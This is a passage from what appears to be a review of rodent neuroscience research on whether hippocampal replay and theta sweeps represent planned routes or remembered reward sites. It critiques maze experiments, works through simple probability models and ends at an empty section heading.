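Several of the relevant experiments used a W-shaped track with a reward well at the end of each arm. From either side arm the rat has to return to the centre, and from the centre it has to go to the side arm it did not visit last. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, nine rats got 80.8% of the choices at the centre right by the end of one day's training, so we can predict a trained rat's choices well without using replay, just by assuming it will alternate.

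In *Hippocampal SWR Activity Predicts Correct Decisions during the Initial Learning* (2013), Singer, Carr and colleagues recorded from CA1 and CA3 while five rats learned the task on one new track and later on a second. They analysed ripples that occurred while the rat sat almost still near the centre well, before it chose a side arm. Every return to the centre earned a reward, so the rat's most recent reward was the same before correct choices and errors.

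For each pair of place cells, the experimenters measured how often both cells fired in the same ripple. While rats chose correctly less than 65% of the time, this rate did not differ between correct choices and errors. In the first session with 65% to 85% correct and the first above 85%, pairs fired together more often before correct choices than before errors. Once rats performed well consistently, the difference disappeared on the first track and was no greater than in shuffled data on the second.

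To predict single trials in the two learning stages, Singer and colleagues drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect trials, fitted a model to half of them and tested it on the rest. The proportion of cell pairs that fired together predicted with 60% accuracy whether the next choice would be correct, compared with only 52% for the proportion of single cells that fired. The rat's previous choice from the centre well predicted the outcome with 56% accuracy, because rats tended to choose correctly after an error. The number of ripples, the time spent at the well and the direction the rat faced did not explain the result.

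The pairs predicted with 60% accuracy and the previous trial with 56%, so the previous trial cannot be the whole explanation. But the experimenters tested the predictors separately, and only a combined model could show how much the pairs added to what history predicted. The learning stages also had only 39 errors, compared with 140 correct trials. Of 778 pairs, 605 never fired together before an error, and only 27 never did so before a correct choice. The raw counts exaggerate this contrast because each pair had over three times as many correct trials in which to fire together. The balanced samples used for prediction avoid that problem.

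The activity predicted whether the rat would choose correctly, but the decoded paths did not reliably predict which way it would turn. Before correct choices, replay covered both side arms. It significantly favoured the correct arm only on the second track, in the first session with more than 85% correct choices, and that result is based on 21 ripples.

Comparing correct and incorrect trials can therefore show that correct choices tend to follow strong reactivation, but not why. Singer and colleagues favour the explanation that the rat compared the two arms by replaying both, and other brain areas made the choice. But the rat may instead have been more attentive on some trials, and attention both strengthened the reactivation and helped it remember the last arm it visited. Errors that followed replay of the wrong arm would be stronger evidence for planning, but Gillespie and colleagues found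 no consistent pattern of such errors in their eight-arm maze. Comparisons of correct and incorrect choices after theta sweeps also can't show why the two are related.

### Which arm the replay shows

Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019), in *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*, separated the possible paths more clearly. They recorded the same 216 CA1 cells and 154 prefrontal cells in six rats through all eight sessions of a day's learning on a W-track. Their decoder could distinguish between the four runs connecting the wells and between forward and reverse replay.

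At the centre well, 202 of 293 forward replays on correct trials (69%) ran outward along one of the side arms. Before errors the figure was 45%, and the bias towards outward paths was gone. This agrees with the earlier finding that replay differs before errors. But the outward replays on correct trials did not significantly favour the path the rat was about to take, with 111 following that path and 91 following the alternative. A classifier that used the number of forward replays of each path could not predict the rat's choice at any stage of learning.

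The result was different at the side wells, where 44% of forward replays showed the run the rat was about to make and 27% showed the alternative. The classifier could predict the run in late sessions but not in early ones, which Shin and colleagues interpret as a shift towards planning as the rat learns. However, the alternative run starts from the other side well, so the comparison is between replay of the rat's own arm and replay of the opposite arm. In late sessions the rats made the correct return run 97% of the time, so their location already predicted it almost perfectly. The change with learning is therefore not evidence that replay adds information about a choice.

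Prefrontal activity did distinguish between the options at the centre. When the hippocampus replayed the path the rat took, joint hippocampal and prefrontal activity matched that path more strongly than the alternative, but there was no such difference when the hippocampus replayed the path not taken. For future paths, the difference appeared only late in learning. Shin and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus replays the possible paths and the prefrontal cortex selects among them. The prefrontal cortex might also have already selected a path before the replay, in which case its activity would match replays of that path better even if they had no effect on the decision.

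A later experiment gives some support to this second reading. In *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning*, den Bakker and Kloosterman (2025) found that prefrontal neurons reliably predicted a rat's upcoming choice, but their response to ripples did not seem to be the main reason. About 81% of the neurons did not change their firing after ripples. The journal's reviewers considered the evidence incomplete for some conclusions, including the claim that one group of neurons represents distant places during ripples and a separate group does so at other times.

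### Lasting goals and recent visits

The W-track tests working memory, because the rat must remember which arm it visited last. Other tasks test reference memory, knowledge that stays useful over many trials, such as which arms contain food. Xu, Baracskay and colleagues (2019), in *Assembly responses of hippocampal CA1 place cells predict learned behavior*, compared the two in a radial eight-arm maze. In some tasks they changed a few of the rewarded arms, so rats had to update their reference memory, while a control task required only working memory.

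When the rat was at the centre of the maze, replay in the reference-memory tasks favoured the arm the rat would choose next, whereas replay in the working-memory task favoured the arm it had just visited. Xu's (2017) thesis on the same tasks, *Reactivation of the hippocampal cognitive map in goal-directed spatial tasks*, reports that replay at the centre ran forwards in the reference-memory tasks and in reverse in the working-memory task.

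So in the same kind of maze, replay can match the rat's future choices or its past ones, depending on what the rat has to remember. A match with the future resembles planning, but in a reference-memory task the next arm is usually one that contains food, so replay that favoured all such arms equally would also match the next choice more often than chance. The crucial comparison is between replay of the rewarded arm the rat chooses next and replay of the other rewarded arms available at that moment.

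A similar ambiguity arises in *Episodic-like memory trace in awake replay of hippocampal place cell activity sequences* (Takahashi, 2015). Rats switched between three subtasks in one maze, and replay differed with the subtask as well as the path. Only replay at the decision point reliably predicted which type of trial would earn the reward, which shows that replay there reflected the current rule. But the rat's choice matches the rule on correct trials, so only errors could show whether replay follows the rule or the choice.

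The timing of replay may matter too. In *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, replay favoured the current route just before the rat set off and just after it arrived, but not during long pauses. This task-focused replay predicted how accurate later decisions would be. On the W-track, by contrast, Shin and colleagues found replays of past and future paths mixed throughout the pause.

### Replay of a place the rat avoids

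The match between replay and choice can also understate how much a rat uses replay. Wu, Haggerty and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval*, gave rats mild foot shocks in one zone of a track. When the rats later returned to the track, they avoided that zone, but replay during their pauses depicted paths from where they were to it.

Replaying the path to the shock might be what makes the rat turn back, but such a replay would count as a failed prediction if we scored replay by whether the rat then followed the replayed path. To test whether replay has this effect, one would compare how often the rat turns back after such a replay with how often it does so after a similar pause without one. The experiment shows that replay can depict an important place the rat does not intend to enter. This is consistent with the rat retrieving a fear memory, or with it planning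 by considering a bad option and rejecting it.

In the eight-arm maze, replay of the old goal did not seem to work as this kind of warning. But an empty well is much less serious than a shock, so the result may not carry over to tasks that use shocks.

### Avoidance of the path just taken

Replay that avoids the path an animal has just taken can appear to predict its next choice. Mallory and colleagues found that for about three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just taken. Later in the pause, replay of past experience became more common. In their simulated network, fatigue in recently active cells was enough to produce the avoidance, without any information about where the animal would go next.

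Replay that only avoids the path just taken can seem to predict the next choice, especially when there are few options. Suppose a rat at a four-way junction never turns straight back, and replay shows one of the other three directions at random. Replay then matches the rat's next direction a third of the time instead of a quarter. With eight arms, the same rule raises the match only from 12.5% to 14.3%. With two arms, it raises the match from 50% to 100%, because only the other arm is left. On a W-track, that arm is also the correct choice.

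The replays that Shin and colleagues recorded at the centre well may contain a small effect of this kind. Among reverse replays on correct trials, 146 showed the path the rat had just taken and 177 showed the path from the other arm, which it visited next. With forward replays included, 288 showed the next arm and 237 the last one, so 55% matched the next choice. After pooling the two directions, weak prediction of the next choice and avoidance of the last arm would explain this result equally well.

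Avoidance may help to explain the weaker match with the past path in the open arena, but it does not explain why the angles to the future path clustered around zero. A rat can avoid its last path in many ways that do not lead towards its next destination, so the cluster requires some attraction to particular places or routes.

Researchers can separate avoidance from prediction by excluding the last path and testing whether replay favours the chosen option over the others that remain. They can also look at replays that occur more than three seconds after the rat stops. Gillespie and colleagues could separate the two in the eight-arm maze, and they found at most a slight preference for the next arm.

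### Prediction while a preference changes

Two newer experiments provide better evidence that replay is related to particular choices. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (Tong, Xing and colleagues, 2025), rats chose between two sides of a T-maze. At first, one side gave sugar water for 4 seconds and the other for 2. After five days, the experimenters raised the smaller reward to 8 seconds. The rats went one or two days without a clear preference before they came to prefer the 8-second reward.

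The experimenters recorded place cells in six of the rats and used replay at the start of the maze to predict the next choice. On the last day before the new preference appeared, the predictions were correct on 65.7% of 70 trials (P = 0.006). Accuracy was 50.6% while the rats still held the old preference and 53.1% on the first day of the new one. Four rats had an earlier day on which the rewards had changed but their behaviour had not begun to shift, and accuracy on that day was 44.1%. Replay did not predict the previous choice in any of these periods.

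A shared preference for one side probably doesn't explain why replay predicted the next choice, because it did so only when the rats had no clear preference. Avoidance of the last side doesn't explain it either. On the critical day, replay matched the previous choice 45.1% of the time, so it showed the other side about 55% of the time. If that were the only link between replay and choice, replay would have matched the next choice only about 55% of the time, even in a rat that alternated perfectly.

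The evidence that prediction was confined to this period is weaker. Tong and colleagues tested each period against chance, which does not show that the periods differ from one another. A simple comparison of proportions gives a P-value of about 0.06 for the difference from the old-preference period and about 0.14 for the difference from the new-preference period. A model that combined replay with the rat's recent choices and rewards would also be a stronger test of whether replay adds information beyond them. Still, replay might help with a decision in this kind of situation, because habit no longer determines the choice.

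The other experiment tested whether replay can concern a choice beyond the next one. Rats had to use information across several actions separated in time. Replay of distant parts of the maze matched choices that the rats made after completing an intervening subtask, but only when the replayed information could reduce how much they had to remember. The experimenters interpret this as forethought.

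This finding is hard to attribute to the rat's current heading or next movement, because another task came in between. The effect also depended on memory load, which makes a general preference for one route a less likely explanation. But a rat that had already decided where to go later might replay the place to keep it in memory. Replay would then match the later choice, and might be necessary for it, although the decision was made earlier or elsewhere. The result is good evidence that replay can serve a future action, but weaker evidence that it selects the action.

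### What separates the tasks

| Task | Novelty and training | What the rat has to remember | Relation of replay to the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena (Pfeiffer and Foster) | Trained rats, new home well each day | Location of the home well | Matched the coming path on average |
| Eight-arm maze with moving goal (Gillespie and colleagues) | Highly trained, goal moved within the session | Current goal arm | Little or no prediction; old goal favoured |
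| W-track, centre well (Singer and colleagues) | New tracks, rats still learning | Last side arm | Amount of joint firing predicted correct choices (60%); both arms replayed |
| W-track, centre well (Shin and colleagues) | New track, one day of learning | Last side arm | Content did not predict the choice |
| W-track, side wells (Shin and colleagues) | Same rats and track | Fixed rule to return to the centre | Predicted the run late in learning |
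| Radial maze, reference memory (Xu and colleagues) | Some rewarded arms changed | Which arms are rewarded | Favoured the next arm |
| Radial maze, working memory (Xu and colleagues) | Control task | Recent visits | Favoured the previous arm |
| Track with a shock zone (Wu and colleagues) | Return to the track after shocks | Location of the shock | Showed a place the rat then avoided |
| T-maze with changed rewards (Tong and colleagues) | Trained rats, new reward amounts | Which side gives more | Predicted the choice only as the old preference faded (65.7%) |
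| Task with an intervening subtask | Trained rats, several steps | Information for a later choice | Matched the later choice when this reduced memory load |

The results in the table fit better with the idea that replay favours places of lasting importance to the rat than with an explanation based on novelty or memory load alone. A fixed home well or a rewarded arm is often also the next destination, so replay matches the coming path on average. The match weakens or disappears when the next choice depends on the last visit or when the goal has just moved. Replay of the shock zone also fits, because the zone was important to the rats even though they avoided it. Novelty does not explain the disagreement between studies, because rats on a new W-track replayed both options at the centre well. Memory load alone does not explain it either, because replay in tasks that relied on working memory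 	matched the future choice in some cases, the previous arm in others and neither in others.

This explanation supports the memory view for most of the average matches. It works less well for the T-maze and the task with a subtask, where replay was related to choices that a lasting preference could not easily explain. Neither experiment has shown how much replay improves predictions of the next choice once a model includes the rat's full history, but they make it unlikely that reward memory and avoidance of recent paths explain every match.

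## Whether replay that ends at a reward site represents a goal

If replay favours places of lasting importance, a replay that ends at a water well doesn't have to mean that the rat intends to go there. It may just be a sample from the rat's world model. On this account, the hippocampus generates paths partly at random, and these paths are more likely to include places where the rat has found reward, whatever the rat is about to do.

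Even a modest weight produces a clear excess. Suppose well $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the probability that a replay ends there is its share of the total:

$$P(\text{end at } j)=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If all 36 wells in the open arena have equal weight, each gets 1/36 of the replay endings, or 2.8%. If the weight of one well triples because it often gives milk, its share rises to 3/38, or 7.9%. Out of 380 replays, 30 would then end at that well and 10 at each of the others. Replays would end at that well three times as often as at any other, even though nothing in the model represents a goal.

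With fixed weights, though, the share stays at 7.9% whether or not the rat is about to go to that well. If replay represented a goal, the share should be higher when the rat intends to go there. In the open arena, replay represented home less strongly before trips elsewhere, which fixed weights cannot explain.

### Random paths through a map

A real replay also has to pass through the places on the way to its endpoint. *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion* (Stella, Baracskay and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hippocampus can produce such paths without copying those the rat took. Four rats chased scattered food pellets around a circular arena 1.2 metres across, then rested in a separate box from which they could not see the arena. The experimenters recorded between 100 and 383 likely pyramidal cells per rat and decoded the cells' activity during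 ripples in the rest period.

The distance between two points on a replayed path grew roughly with the square root of the time between them, as in a random walk. The rats' own paths did not follow this rule, so replay was not repeating their runs. The starting points of replays were spread almost evenly across the arena, regardless of where the rats had spent most of their time. The first step had no preferred direction in the middle of the arena, but it did near the wall.

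The foraging task had no fixed goal, so these results describe replay without one. *Memories of movement are replayed randomly during sleep*, a news page from Stella's then institute, ISTA, quotes him on the next question: "How is randomness affected when the rat has an intention?" In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, simulations without rewards or goals also produced random walks, provided the agent had experienced all parts of the environment equally.

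Replay during a task may not be this random. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* reports that replay spread out faster while rats were awake and doing a spatial memory task than while the same rats slept afterwards. The animals' state therefore seems to matter as well as the task, so data from resting animals may not describe replay when an animal pauses before a run.

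Stella and colleagues suggest that salient experiences could bias a default process that is otherwise random. To see what a bias towards reward would do, imagine a random walk over a six-by-six grid of wells. At each step it moves to a neighbouring well with a probability proportional to that well's weight. Over a long walk, the share of time at well $i$ is

$$\pi_i \propto w_i\sum_{j\text{ next to }i} w_j$$

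If all the weights are 1, the walk spends 4/120 of its time, or 3.3%, at each interior well of the grid. If a home well near the centre has a weight of 3, its share rises to 12/136, or 8.8%. The share of each neighbouring well rises to 6/136, or 4.4%, because the walk often passes through it on the way to or from home.

The extra weight on home affects this walk's next step only when the walk is right next to home. From three wells away, it makes a step towards home no more likely. In the open arena, however, replays before trips home matched the rat's upcoming path over much of its length, which a purely local bias cannot easily explain. The bias would work at a distance if the extra weight spread to the places leading to the reward, as it does when an animal stores values for those places.

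The same map can also produce very different kinds of path. McNamee, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible modulation of sequence generation in the entorhinal-hippocampal system*, describe replay with a "generator", a rule for how probability moves from place to place over time. If $p_0$ lists the probability of each place at the start and $O$ is the generator, the probabilities after time $t$ are

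$$p_t=p_0\,e^{tO}$$

They propose that grid cells in the entorhinal cortex store the generator as a set of components, each with its own spatial scale. Changing the strength of these components changes how the replayed position moves. It can wander like a diffusing particle, make occasional long jumps, or cycle through places more systematically.

This could explain why replay looks random during rest and more directed during a task, without the hippocampus storing separate paths for each. It also means a long, fairly direct replay is not evidence of a goal on its own, because a change in the generator could produce such a replay.

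### Adding a goal to the sampling

A sampling process can also have a goal. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* simulated a network of place cells in which a memory trace of the home well's location biased how activity spread. The network did not store whole runs, yet it produced paths to home that the simulated animal had never taken. But the simulation included only one path before each trip, whereas rats usually produce several in different directions.

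Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, get this variety by adding noise. Their model represents a location by a pattern of grid-cell activity, $s$. While exploring, it learns a set of connections, $W$, that converts a small change in this pattern into the movement that caused it. To imagine a path, the model applies $W$ to the difference between the goal pattern $s^*$ and the pattern at the current imagined location, $\hat s_t$:

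$$a_t=W(s^*-\hat s_t)+\text{noise}$$

The result, $a_t$, is a movement roughly towards the goal. The model predicts where this movement would lead, treats the predicted place as its new location and repeats the process. The paths run almost straight to the goal when there is little noise. More noise makes them vary widely, though they still tend towards the goal, and Lin and colleagues judge that these noisier paths resemble the replays from the open arena.

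The model can also generate paths through a quarter of the arena that it never explored. When the modellers add forces that push the path away from obstacles, it goes around barriers much as replay does in rats, although they compared the paths with the rat data by eye. The model shows that sampling can be both random and directed at a goal, but because the modellers supplied both the goal and the repulsion, it cannot show that the hippocampus receives a goal signal.

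Replay could also reflect both a goal signal and extra weight for rewarded places. In the example with 36 wells, suppose that home has a weight of 3, every other well has a weight of 1, and a well's weight doubles when it is the next destination. Before a trip home, 6/41 of replays (14.6%) would end at home. Before a trip to another well, 3/39 (7.7%) would end at home and 2/39 (5.1%) at the destination.

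Replay would then favour home even when the rat was about to go elsewhere, although the goal did influence replay. Looking only at which well was the most common endpoint would miss this influence. A better test is whether a well's share of replay endpoints changes when it becomes the destination while its reward history stays the same. The eight-arm maze experiment came close to this test because the upcoming arm had often not been the goal before. Any effect of the goal in that experiment was weak.

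### Food in an arm the rat has never entered

In most experiments, the rat has already eaten or drunk at the place that replay tends to lead to. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, tested whether seeing food at a place is enough to produce this bias. Four rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track, where a transparent barrier kept them out of both arms. The experimenters then put food in one arm while each rat watched. The rat rested for at least an hour before they removed the barrier and let it run through both arms.

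The experimenters used these later runs to find which cells had place fields on each arm and in what order. They then checked whether the cells had already fired in that order, or in reverse, during the rest period. For the arm with food, 120 of 1,628 bursts of firing (7.4%) matched, compared with 4.9% expected by chance. For the other arm, 73 of 1,657 (4.4%) matched, which is about the same as chance. In a rest period before the rats had seen the track, sequences for the food arm were no more common than expected by chance.

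All four rats first turned towards the arm where they had seen the food, although the food was no longer there. They had not yet entered that arm when the sequences occurred, so the sequences cannot have been replays of earlier runs, and a record of rewards eaten there cannot explain them. If a world model gives extra weight to rewarded places, seeing food must be enough to add that weight.

The paper's original title called the sequences "desired paths". Reviewers objected that a rat planning a route to the food should produce mostly forward sequences, whereas forward and reverse sequences were about equally common (6.9% and 7.8%). Ólafsdóttir and colleagues dropped the phrase and no longer linked the result directly to planning. The sequences were also spread fairly evenly along the arm. They therefore show that the rats' interest affected which arm the hippocampus represented, but not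 that the food was the endpoint of a plan.

The effect is also small. The matches exceeded chance by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly 40 events across four rats, and one rat contributed only nine matching events. The reviewers worried that comparing firing orders might produce false positives. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues then applied Bayesian decoding to the activity of the three rats with the most cells and found nearly the same difference, 7.6% for the food arm and 4.8% for the other.

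### When the rat wants something else

Changing what the rat wants without moving the rewards is a more direct way to distinguish a goal from a memory of reward. One experiment used a T-maze with food on one side and water on the other. The rats were hungry on some days and thirsty on others. They preferred food when hungry and water when thirsty, but replay favoured the side they preferred less.

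Replay favored the side the rat preferred less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the end of a replayed path were the rat's current goal. Fixed weights don't explain this bias either, because it changed with the rat's needs while the maze's layout stayed the same. Some other process must have raised the weight of the less preferred side.

A hungry rat may replay the route to the water because it rarely goes there. The replay may also prepare the rat to take that route later, when it is thirsty, or represent an option that the rat considers and then rejects.

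If hunger and thirst alternate daily, replay before the first run of the day could help to separate these explanations. The rat prefers today the side it neglected yesterday. If neglect alone biases replay, replay should therefore favour today's preferred side at first, and reverse only as the rat begins to neglect the other side.

Replay on error trials also suggests that the weights are not fixed. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, rats had to return to a place where they had just found a reward. As the session went on, replay came to end at that place more often on correct trials, but not on trials where the rat then went wrong. If replay reflected a fixed record of reward, the bias should appear on both kinds of trial. But a rat that has forgotten where the reward was has lost both the memory and the goal, so the comparison cannot show which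 of the two produces the bias. The bias was also absent on trials that followed a five-minute delay.

### Reward layouts and the nucleus reuniens

In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate signal that could adjust replay when rewards move. They tried to weaken it by silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the medial prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus.

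Rats ran along a 2-metre track with ten identical wells, collecting water at one end, a middle well, the other end and the middle well again on the way back. The middle well stayed the same for a block of 4 to 15 trials, changed for the second block and returned to its original place for the third. Lights and a ready supply of water at the new well marked each change. After that, the rats had to lick at the correct well for about a second before water came.

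The experimenters recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons in nine rats. The cells represented position in much the same way across blocks. A decoder fitted to all the blocks together had an average error of 12.6 centimetres, compared with 12.7 for decoders fitted to each block separately. But 40% of the cells with stable place fields changed their firing rate when the middle well moved.

Golipour and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by splitting the activity into components that varied with position and one that varied with the block. The position components explained 40% of the variance and the block component about 5%. The block component was nearly at right angles to the position components, so the block signal could change with little effect on the position signal. Along the block component, blocks with different middle wells were about twice as far apart as the first and third blocks,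 which had the same middle well. A slow drift over the session would instead have put the first and third blocks furthest apart.

A decoder could also identify the current reward layout from two seconds of activity. It was right 71% of the time in CA1 and about 75% in both the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens. It worked both while the rats ran and while they licked at a well, and the signal switched within one or two trials of a change in layout.

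Golipour and colleagues call this signal a "goal state", but they define it as the layout of rewards in the block, not the rat's next destination. At the start of each journey, they could not predict the next well from activity in either the prefrontal cortex or the nucleus reuniens. The signal is therefore closer to a part of the world model that indicates which wells currently give water. It is not a goal representation in the sense used here, because that should change whenever the rat sets off for a different well.

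The experimenters then decoded CA1 sequences from the three seconds before each departure. They counted sequences that lasted more than 20 milliseconds and reached at least 25 centimetres from the rat, so many of these were short. Before trips to the middle well, the sequences mostly covered the track up to that well and rarely went beyond it. When the well moved, sequences became more common near its new location, and this change reversed when the experimenters restored the original layout.

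This may not show planning, because a rat at the end of the track always goes to the middle well next, so the layout and the rat's location together determine its destination. Sequences that favoured the well currently giving water would look the same. Trips from the middle well to the ends are more informative because both ends always gave water. Before these trips, sequences modestly favoured the end the rat was about to visit over the path it had just taken. The reward layout alone cannot explain that bias, though avoidance of the path just taken could.

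In four of the rats, Golipour and colleagues used a light-sensitive protein to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens. Decoding of the layout from CA1 fell from 72.8% to 65.6%, while decoding of position did not change significantly. Sequences before departure were as frequent and about as long as they were without silencing. But on trips to the middle well, their bias toward the well over the halfway point of the journey was weaker. In a direct comparison of sessions with and without silencing, this difference was narrowly significant (P = 0.038).

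The evidence that silencing removed information about the layout from the sequences themselves is weaker. Without silencing, a decoder identified the layout from a single sequence 60.8% of the time, significantly above the chance level of 55.2%. With silencing, it was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above the chance level of 55.9%. The experimenters did not test the two conditions against each other. The 2.4-point difference in accuracy is about twice its standard error, so a direct test would probably have been borderline.

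The rats' accuracy was 89.5% without silencing and 86.5% with it (P = 0.519), so weakening the bias in the sequences had no clear effect on their choices. But Golipour and colleagues cite earlier work in which rats with hippocampal damage learned and performed the task normally, so accuracy on this track cannot be used to tell whether the sequences help with planning. They suggest that the sequences may matter more in complex environments, which they did not test. A maze where rats could travel to different wells from the same starting point, with the same reward layout, would also show whether the sequences follow the layout or the rat's next destination.

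## Theta sweeps as the planning signal

In the eight-arm maze, replay favoured old goals and barely predicted the next choice, yet the rats usually chose well, so something else must have guided them. Theta sweeps are an obvious candidate because they occur while a rat is moving or hesitating, which is when it has to choose. Gillespie and colleagues raised this possibility, which implies that replay maintains the map during pauses and theta sweeps use it to support the choice in progress. If so, sweeps should point towards the current goal rather than old ones, shift when the goal moves, and differ between correct choices and errors.

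### Both options before a choice

At a junction, rats sometimes stop and turn their heads towards one option and then the other. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that activity in CA3 briefly represented the paths ahead when rats paused there, as if the rat were imagining each option. In 2015, Wikenheiser and Redish reported that theta sweeps reached further ahead when the rat was heading for a more distant reward, which links the sweeps to the current goal. Sweeps also get longer when rats run faster, so comparisons of sweep length have to take speed into account.

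Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, note that the activity at junctions accompanied head scanning and occurred about once a second or less, which is too slow for an animal that has to decide while running. They recorded 1,756 hippocampal cells in 12 rats that alternated between the left and right arms of a forked maze. As a rat ran up the central stem, cells with fields in the left arm could fire in one theta cycle and cells with fields in the right arm in the next, about an eighth of a second later.

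Decoding the whole population revealed 141 periods in which the represented arm alternated over at least four successive theta cycles. Shuffling the order of the cycles rarely produced as much alternation (P = 0.0034), and 93 of the 141 periods passed a shuffle test individually. The alternation often occurred while the animals were running fast and not making head scans.

The decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would choose. This pattern might well appear either if the rat was still comparing its options or if its hippocampus represented whatever lay ahead. In *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) favour a broad interpretation, in which such activity represents alternatives to the present in general, not only expected futures.

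In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav recorded from CA1 and the prefrontal cortex as rats learned the W-track task. Over the several seconds of a run, firing in both regions predicted the rat's current choice above chance, even on the stem that all runs shared. Within single theta cycles, hippocampal sweeps covered the alternatives, while similar sequences in the prefrontal cortex predicted the coming choice. Sweeps in both regions also reached further ahead on outbound runs, when the rat had to choose a side arm, than on the way back.

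These results fit the suggestion by Shin and colleagues that the hippocampus supplies options and the prefrontal cortex selects one. The error trials are harder to fit with the proposed division of labour, in which theta sweeps support the choice and replay only maintains the map. On those trials, replay in the pause beforehand was impaired but the theta sequences and the slower activity were preserved, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Perhaps the rat makes the mistake during the pause, and theta activity then guides it along the route it has already picked, whether right or wrong.

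### Alternation without a choice

Theta sweeps alternate between left and right even where there are no maze arms to compare. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of cells at once in the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring parasubiculum of 16 rats foraging in an open arena. The sweep typically ran forwards and to the left of the rat's head on one theta cycle and to the right on the next, at an average angle of about 24 degrees. Three successive sweeps alternated 80% of the time, compared with 61% when the experimenters shuffled the directions. Place cells in the hippocampus showed the same pattern about 19 milliseconds later, so they may inherit it from the entorhinal cortex.

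The alternation continued during REM sleep and in a rat exploring an unfamiliar room in the dark. On raised tracks, sweeps ran off the sides into empty space, and in the arena they continued through the walls. The rats had never been to these places and could not go there, so the sweeps were not a comparison of routes the rats could take.

Vollan and colleagues propose that the alternation covers the surroundings efficiently. They simulated an agent that aimed each sweep where it would overlap least with the area earlier sweeps had covered. The sweeps came to alternate between about 33 degrees left and right of the agent's path, although the simulation had no rule requiring alternation. In the brain, firing-rate adaptation (fatigue in recently active cells) could have the same effect by favouring the other side on the next cycle.

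Sweeps that alternate to the left and right of the animal's heading could explain why decoded sweeps seem to enter the two arms of a maze in turn. If a sweep runs diagonally off a T-maze, a decoder trained on the maze can only return the best-matching position on the track, which may be in one of the arms. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested this in a simulation. The simulated sweeps travelled about 40 centimetres in a straight line, 20 degrees to the left or right. If the simulated rat is 30 centimetres short of the junction, a left sweep ends about 8 centimetres beyond the junction and 14 centimetres to the left. The nearest part of the track is the left arm, so the decoded path appears to run up the stem and turn left. The next one appears to turn right, although nothing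 in the simulation compares the arms.

Nakano and colleagues then analysed Vollan's recordings from a rat running an alternation task on an M-shaped maze. As expected, near the junction, hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms, and matching activity in the entorhinal region preceded them. The sweeps also alternated on the way back, when the rule always required a turn into the central arm, and at corners where the track went only one way.

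Kay and colleagues found that cells fired on every other theta cycle more often when rats approached the junction than when they ran back down the stem. This difference could mean that the alternation is related to choice, but fixed left and right sweeps could also produce it, because a rat running back down the stem has no side arms ahead for the sweeps to reach.

The M-maze analysis used only one rat, so it cannot show that all sweeps at junctions arise this way. Vollan and colleagues also allow that training might align sweeps with goals or with paths around obstacles. Nakano and colleagues propose a direct test using an F-shaped maze, which has both choice arms on the same side of the stem. Sweeps that alternate between these arms would have to depend on the task, because a fixed left-right alternation would send every other sweep to the side with no arms.

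### Goal direction on the Honeycomb maze

Rats usually face and run towards the place they want to reach, so a sweep ahead of the rat usually also runs towards its goal. Yu and colleagues separated these two directions with recordings from the Honeycomb maze, a 2-metre-wide array of 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower individually. The rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, the rat steps onto one, and this repeats until the rat reaches an unmarked goal platform with food. Because the rat often has to approach the goal indirectly and tends to turn on the spot while it waits, the directions of its goal, movement and head often differ.

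The recordings came from five well-trained rats, with about 105 place cells each, and yielded 137,651 sweeps. To measure how well the sweeps lined up with a reference direction, Yu and colleagues took the angle $\theta_i$ between each sweep and that direction and calculated

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\theta_i\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sin\theta_i\Big)^2}$$

$R$ is 0 if the angles are spread evenly around the circle and 1 if they are all the same. The angles were usually centred close to zero, so a high $R$ means the sweeps tended to point in the reference direction.

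$R$ was highest for the goal, lower for movement and lowest for the head. The published P-value for the difference between goal and movement is 0.0016, but a paired test on five rats with the published t-statistic of 4.65 gives a P-value of about 0.01, which is weaker but still significant. The sweeps still aligned with the goal after Yu and colleagues statistically removed the effect of movement direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps ran backwards relative to its movement.

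Neither an excess of place fields at the goal nor cells that simply fired faster during sweeps towards it explained the result. For four of the rats, the experimenters later moved the goal, and sweeps then pointed more towards the new goal than the old one (one-sided P = 0.022). These rats had already learned to go to the new goal, so the comparison cannot show whether sweeps change faster than replay. The fifth rat kept returning to the old goal despite extended training, and Yu and colleagues excluded it. Its sweeps could have helped test whether sweeps reflect where a rat means to go, since they should then have kept pointing to the old goal.

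### Sweeps before correct choices and errors

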